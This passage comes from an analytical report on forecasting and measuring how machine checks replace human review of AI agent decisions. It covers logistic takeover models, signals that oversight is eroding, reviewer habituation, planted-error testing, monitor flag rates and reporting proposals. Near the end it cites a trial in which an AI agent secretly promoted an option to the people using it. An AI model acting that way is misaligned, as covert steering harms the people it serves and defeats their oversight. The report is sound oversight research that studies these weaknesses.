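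start + takeover time × [0.5 + ln(r/(1 − r))/4.39]

where r is that level divided by the ceiling. For a start in 2029, a takeover time of nine years and a ceiling of 70%, the share reaches 50% when r is 0.714. The bracket is then 0.71, and the date is 2029 + 6.4, or 2035.

The three roles are:

- **Low-risk digital approvals**, such as routine shell commands and minor code changes. The shortest takeover time, two years, comes from the spread of allow-rules in Claude Code, and the longest, nine years, is the median of the earlier checking jobs. OpenAI's reviewing agent handled 99.6% of the requests that used to go to people, so the ceiling could be very high, but some organisations may keep manual approval.
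- **Professional sign-off**, such as approving loans, contracts or prescription renewals. Takeover times run from five years, Gupta and Kumar's setting for agents, to the 20 years that Narayanan's view suggests. Utah's plan for prescription renewals would allow a machine share of 90–95%. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, a radiologist still read every mammogram.
- **Legally required decisions**, which the law reserves for a person, such as denying an insurance claim on medical grounds in Washington. The ceiling is zero while the law stands and organisations obey it. The middle case assumes that waivers cover 10% of these decisions, and the fast case that places with 60% of them repeal the requirement.

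| Role and case | Start | Takeover time | Ceiling | Machine share passes 50% | Machine share passes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital approvals, fast | 2026 | 2 years | 98% | 2027 | 2028 |
| Digital approvals, middle | 2026 | 4 years | 95% | 2028 | 2030 |
| Digital approvals, slow | 2027 | 9 years | 85% | 2032 | Never |
| Professional sign-off, fast | 2027 | 5 years | 95% | 2029 | 2032 |
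| Professional sign-off, middle | 2029 | 9 years | 70% | 2035 | Never |
| Professional sign-off, slow | 2033 | 20 years | 40% | Never | Never |
| Legally required, fast | 2030 | 5 years | 60% | 2034 | Never |
| Legally required, middle | 2030 | 9 years | 10% | Never | Never |
| Legally required, slow | None | None | 0% | Never | Never |

The three cases imply that the machine share of digital approvals at the end of 2026 is about 49%, 24% or 9%. This range seems reasonable because coding agents already run many commands without human approval, but most developers in the LeadDev survey said people still review most or all AI-generated code. A good measurement of today's share would rule out at least one case.

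The inputs for professional sign-off are much less certain. At the pace so far, Doctronic's pilot in Utah would finish its first phase in late 2028. That is one reason to put the middle estimate of the start date at 2029, but the pilot involves only one company renewing prescriptions. No measurements support the assumed ceilings of 70% and 40%. "Professional sign-off" also combines tasks that will probably change at very different times, so an average could hide both a fast change in loan approval and no change in surgery.

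Adoption may not follow a smooth curve after a legal change, because insurers could have software ready and switch within weeks of a repeal. The table also counts nominal checks as human checks, so its dates are later than the point when people will stop having a real influence on decisions.

### The input that matters most

One way to compare the inputs is to start from the middle case for professional sign-off and change one at a time:

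| Input changed | Range | Machine share passes 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2027 to 2033 | 2033 to 2039 |
| Takeover time | 5 to 20 years | 2032 to 2043 |
| Ceiling | 95% down to 40% | 2033 to never |

The ceiling matters most here, as it does for legally required decisions, because it determines whether machines ever make half of the decisions. It is also the hardest number to estimate from early data.

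For digital approvals, the 50% date depends more on the takeover time than on the ceiling. In the middle case, lengthening the takeover time from two years to nine moves that date from 2027 to 2030, while lowering the ceiling from 98% to 85% leaves it in 2028. However, the share can pass 90% only if the ceiling is above 90%.

Research priorities should therefore differ by role. Repeated measurements of machine share would improve forecasts for digital approvals within a year or two. For professional sign-off, it would help more to list the decisions in a task and find out which ones the law, insurers or clients would never let a machine make alone.

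### When human checks grow as their share falls

These dates concern shares, so they don't say when reviewers would have less work. Suppose that an organisation's agent decisions grow twelvefold, as merged changes did in Anthropic's largest shared repository, while the human share falls from 95% to 20%:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per day | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Human share | 95% | 20% |
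| Human checks per day | 950 | 2,400 |
| Decisions with no human check | 50 | 9,600 |

People make about 2.5 times as many checks as before, although machines have taken over most of the decisions. Human checks would have fallen only if the number of decisions had grown less than 4.75-fold. The number of decisions that no person checks has risen 192-fold. If the organisation hired no more reviewers, each check would get about 40% of the time it used to.

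Over a longer period, the outcome can depend on the last few per cent. Suppose that decisions start at 1,000 a day in 2026 and double every year, and that machine share follows the middle case for digital approvals, with a ceiling of either 95% or 100%:

| Year | Decisions per day | Human checks, 95% ceiling | Human checks, 100% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 905 | 900 |
| 2028 | 4,000 | 2,100 | 2,000 |
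| 2030 | 16,000 | 2,320 | 1,600 |
| 2032 | 64,000 | 3,940 | 780 |

The two columns are almost identical until 2028, and an employer would be hiring reviewers in both. By 2032, if each check takes as long as before, the employer would need more than four times as many reviewers as in 2026 in one column and slightly fewer than in 2026 in the other. So growth in the number of human checks in the early years is not evidence that oversight roles will last.

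## Adoption signals that would warn of erosion

Machines usually take over many of the decisions in a task only after someone changes a default, loosens a rule or gives reviewers more work. These changes are adoption signals, measurable signs that machine checks are replacing human ones, and some appear months before the machines' share of decisions has risen much. They don't show whether the replacement is harmful. A human check erodes when it disappears or weakens without an adequate replacement, so detecting erosion also requires measuring how many errors get through.

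| Stage | Signal | Who holds the data | What it bears on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | A default changes from asking to not asking | Supplier, often in public release notes | Start, and sudden jumps in share |
| Early | An organisation relaxes its risk threshold | The organisation | Speed and ceiling |
| Early | One person may count as both author and reviewer | Whoever administers the workflow | Whether checks become nominal |
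| Early | A law or regulator exempts a task | Public record | Ceiling |
| Middle | Decisions per reviewer | Employer | Saturation of reviewers |
| Middle | Review time | Employer or software supplier | Chance that a check catches an error |
| Middle | Rejection rate | Employer or software supplier | Chance that a check catches an error |
| Middle | Queue length | Employer | Pressure to drop checks |
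| Late | Machine share | Employer or software supplier | Speed |
| Late | Recruitment of reviewers and juniors | Employers, job sites, statistical agencies | Future supply of skilled reviewers |
| Late | Failure to restore human review | Employer, if it runs a drill | Whether the change is reversible |

### Changes to rules and settings

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes 14 measures for AI companies, describes a permission list of the actions that AI systems may take with each level of human approval, including none. Comparing the list from one quarter to the next would reveal several early signals, such as a new default or a relaxed threshold, before anyone had counted decisions. A company would have to collect permissions from every team and keep the list up to date.

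Changes in permissions can exaggerate the decline in human checking. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, many users had already turned off some of their prompts. A relaxed threshold, such as Meta's for RADAR, can also mean that the machine check has improved. If the riskiest change that could skip human review once had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm and now has a 1 in 2,000 chance, the new rule is safer even though it looks looser.

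When one person can be both author and reviewer, as on the Claude Code team for some changes, the log can show an approval even though no second person has looked at the work. This would support the view that people will stay in place but stop checking. But if an agent wrote the code, the person who assigned the task may be the first human to read it, and probably knows best what it was for. Letting that person approve the code is more worrying if they have an output target.

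Legal exemptions are public, but adoption can be slower than they suggest. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals led to fewer than 600 completed renewals in about nine months. Exemptions are also easy to miss when a regulator creates them by leaving agents out of a rule. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the 2026 revision of US guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models excludes generative and agentic AI, though other duties may still apply to a bank's agents.

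### Reviewers' workload and behaviour

More human checks can reduce safety if each reviewer has too many to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less careful with every request. Safety is highest when the system sends only some of the risky actions to this reviewer, because reviewing all of them would tire the reviewer before the dangerous one arrives. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer at each level of risk. Above that limit, the organisation would add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important ones.

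The number of decisions per reviewer can also fall while the job gets harder, if machines handle the easy ones.

Review time is even easier to misread. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents during seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and compared the first tenth with the last:

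| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half. This interval includes the time a pull request spends waiting, which probably grew as reviewers' backlogs did, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers became more careful. The time a reviewer spends with the work open would be a better measure, although someone can leave a window open without reading it.

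Approvals may also have risen because the agents improved. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests 7 percentage points less often than people's, and by June they approved them 10 points more often. The researchers had no measure of how good the agents' code was, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers' trust was justified or careless.

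A falling rejection rate has the same two explanations. It can also fall because reviewers start correcting proposals themselves instead of sending them back, so *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends also tracking how often they edit proposals. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that oversight is good, since the agent may perform poorly. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

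Queue length shows whether reviewers can keep up, and a growing queue gives an organisation a reason to let machines make more of the decisions. In the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) give the example of an incident in which automated monitors flag 5,000 records of agent activity. At Anthropic, people read about 50 such records a week. At that pace, they would need nearly two years to clear the backlog, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

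Even when the review queue is short, people can be slow to act. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the whole delay, from the agent's action to the fix.

### Four quarterly readings

Suppose an organisation measures its machine share for one task at the end of each quarter and gets 4%, 7%, 12% and 20%. If the share kept rising by 8 percentage points a quarter, as it did in the latest one, it would take almost a year to reach 50%.

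The log-odds suggest a faster change:

| Quarter | Machine share | Log-odds | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4% | −3.18 | |
| 2 | 7% | −2.59 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 12% | −1.99 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 20% | −1.39 | 0.61 |

The log-odds rise by about 0.6 a quarter. At that rate they would reach zero, which corresponds to a 50% share, about 2.3 quarters (1.39/0.6) after the last reading. The takeover time is a little over seven quarters (4.39/0.6).

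The organisation could have made almost the same forecast one quarter earlier, when the share was 12%. It therefore makes sense to act on a steady rise in log-odds instead of waiting for the share to pass some level. If hiring and training a reviewer takes two quarters, an organisation that decides to hire when the share is 20% won't have the new reviewers working until the share is about 45%.

This forecast assumes that the ceiling is 100%. A curve with a ceiling of 40% can produce the same four readings after rounding:

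| Quarter | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 31% | 27% |
| 6 | 45% | 32% |
| 7 | 60% | 36% |

The fifth reading would give some indication of which curve applies, and the sixth would make it fairly clear.

Some published figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much of it goes unchecked, so they aren't machine shares. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result. Treating those figures as machine shares would wrongly give a takeover time of about seven months or less.

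### Recruitment and the ability to go back

Falling hiring of reviewers and junior staff would support the pessimists' argument that firms will run short of experienced people. But it is a late signal, because a firm may stop hiring only after machines have taken over much of the work. It is also ambiguous because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes, headcount depends on funding and the labour market, and can stay high or even rise while agents still need people for part of the work.

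An organisation can estimate in advance how hard it would be to bring human checks back. If the machine check fails, reviewers face 1/(1 − m) times their usual number of decisions, where m is the machine share. That is twice as many at a machine share of 50%, five times at 80% and 20 times at 95%. The organisation could instead slow the agents down until reviewers can keep up. A one-day drill with the machine check turned off would show whether either plan works, but it would be too short to show whether reviewers would tire.

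Restoring human checks also requires people who understand the work. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, partly so that they keep their skills. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of an AI company's research and the staff responsible have to explain it without help from AI. The staff need a thorough grasp of its design and how it behaves, but don't have to explain things that nobody in the field understands. If they fail, work on that piece stops, as does any release that depends on it, until they fix the problem.

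### Planted errors

An organisation can tell healthy replacement from erosion by adding items with known faults to the normal flow of work and counting how many its checks catch. Software has to block any harmful test action before it takes effect. Other fields already run such tests. Pistillo and colleagues mention that US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that screeners see, and that clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester already knows.

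The test should cover people and machines together. If a machine check flags 90% of the planted errors and people act correctly on 80% of those flags, the combined system stops only 72%. If the combined rate holds steady or improves as machines do more of the checking, the replacement is probably healthy.

The catch rate depends on which errors the organisation plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An organisation could raise its catch rate by planting more obvious errors, so it should keep the difficulty constant across tests. It should also count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

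Some kinds of error are easy to leave out of the test. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A test with only inserted mistakes would have missed this weakness.

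People may also be more careful when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than the real one. If their pay depends on that rate, they may learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

The number of planted errors needed to detect a halved catch rate depends on how good the reviewers were to begin with. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level:

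| Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Planted errors needed in each period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 40% | 23 |
| 44% | 22% | 71 |
| 13.6% | 6.8% | 310 |

The 44% is the experts' overall catch rate in *EduPanel*, and the 13.6% is the catch rate of the paid testers who approved commands in Claude Code. If ten reviewers each saw one planted error a week, the test would need about seven weeks in each period for the middle row and seven months for the last. It would take longer if one or two careless reviewers accounted for most of the misses, because the results would be less independent.

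### Re-review by experts and comparisons at equal risk

Having experts re-review a random sample of real work is also worthwhile, because planted errors may not resemble real ones. The experts should have plenty of time and not know what the first reviewer decided. Real faults are rare, so this method requires many more items than testing with planted errors. If 5% of an agent's work is faulty and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 44% to 22%, the share of approved items with a fault would rise only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The experts would have to examine about 4,400 items in each period to detect that change.

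A better design samples from everything that reached the reviewers, including what they rejected. A sample of about 1,420 items would contain 71 faults, and the experts could see how many of those the reviewers had caught. The estimate depends on the experts' accuracy, since they will miss some faults too.

Incident rates show what went wrong, but comparing them between people and machines is misleading if machines get the safer decisions, as they do at Meta. An organisation that can't assign decisions to people and machines at random can at least compare decisions with the same risk score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends recording what kind of review each piece of work received, how serious any defect was, and whether it was found during review, afterwards or in live use. If a growing share of serious defects is found only in live use, the checks before release are probably getting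 weaker.

The same rise in machine share may or may not reduce reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems that need different amounts of human review to be equally reliable. An organisation that switched to the one that needs less review could raise its machine share from 60.8% to 70.4% without losing reliability. If it cut human review by the same amount but kept the old system, reliability would probably fall.

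### What companies and governments publish

AI companies publish some figures on how much of their own agents' work people check. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people therefore read roughly one record in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors passed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 records of internal coding work to people.

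These figures cover only dedicated safety review, not engineers reading code an agent has just written, so they don't mean that people ignore almost everything. They also don't measure how well the reviewers do their job. According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published a test that uses planted errors to check the people who review what the monitors flag.

Suppliers know less about their customers. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but when customers build their own agents on its models, it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it can't reconstruct how those agents' actions fit together or calculate a machine share for them.

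Government data are also limited. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a 2024 review that found only five of 20 US federal agencies had comprehensive data on each of their uses of AI. The EU's database of content moderation decisions records automation, but platforms label it inconsistently. Public incident databases mostly contain failures that have already caused visible harm. Reid and colleagues note that these databases miss the subtler failures that organisations discover internally, which would be more useful for judging whether checks work.

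Surveys cover more organisations but record practices rather than results. In a March 2026 survey, also cited in *Governing at Machine Speed*, 38% of organisations said they monitored their AI systems' activity from end to end, and 17% said they monitored interactions between agents. Organisations without such monitoring would struggle to calculate a machine share for their agents.

### Proposals for mandatory reporting

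Pistillo and colleagues want a US government standards centre, CAISSI, to write a reporting standard for leading AI companies. A company would report:

- the share of planted flaws that get past both its monitors and its human reviewers
- how long people take to review and fix what the monitors flag
- which decisions it reserves for people, such as releasing a model, and any that an agent made anyway
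- how often people override flawed proposals for those decisions.

The last item would test whether the people formally responsible for decisions actually make them. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent secretly promoted an option chose that option 86% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen it without the agent. Apollo already tests monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain work from such a standard, but the measures would be useful whoever ran the tests.

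Existing rules in California focus instead on what AI systems can do, their intended uses, their risks and safety incidents, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). Under SB 53, a 2025 law, large developers also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The bill (*Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*) exempts those assessments from public-records law, so outside researchers can't use them to track human checks.

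In November 2026, California published recommendations that go further, including independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and more transparency about automated AI research (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues write that the state agency behind them also recommended mandatory reporting on how autonomously AI systems carry out research. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

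Some of the proposed figures would be commercially sensitive, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests sharing those only with a limited group, such as key government officials. More importantly, the proposals apply only to companies that develop AI, so banks and hospitals that use agents wouldn't have to report how many decisions pass with no human check or how many errors their reviewers catch.
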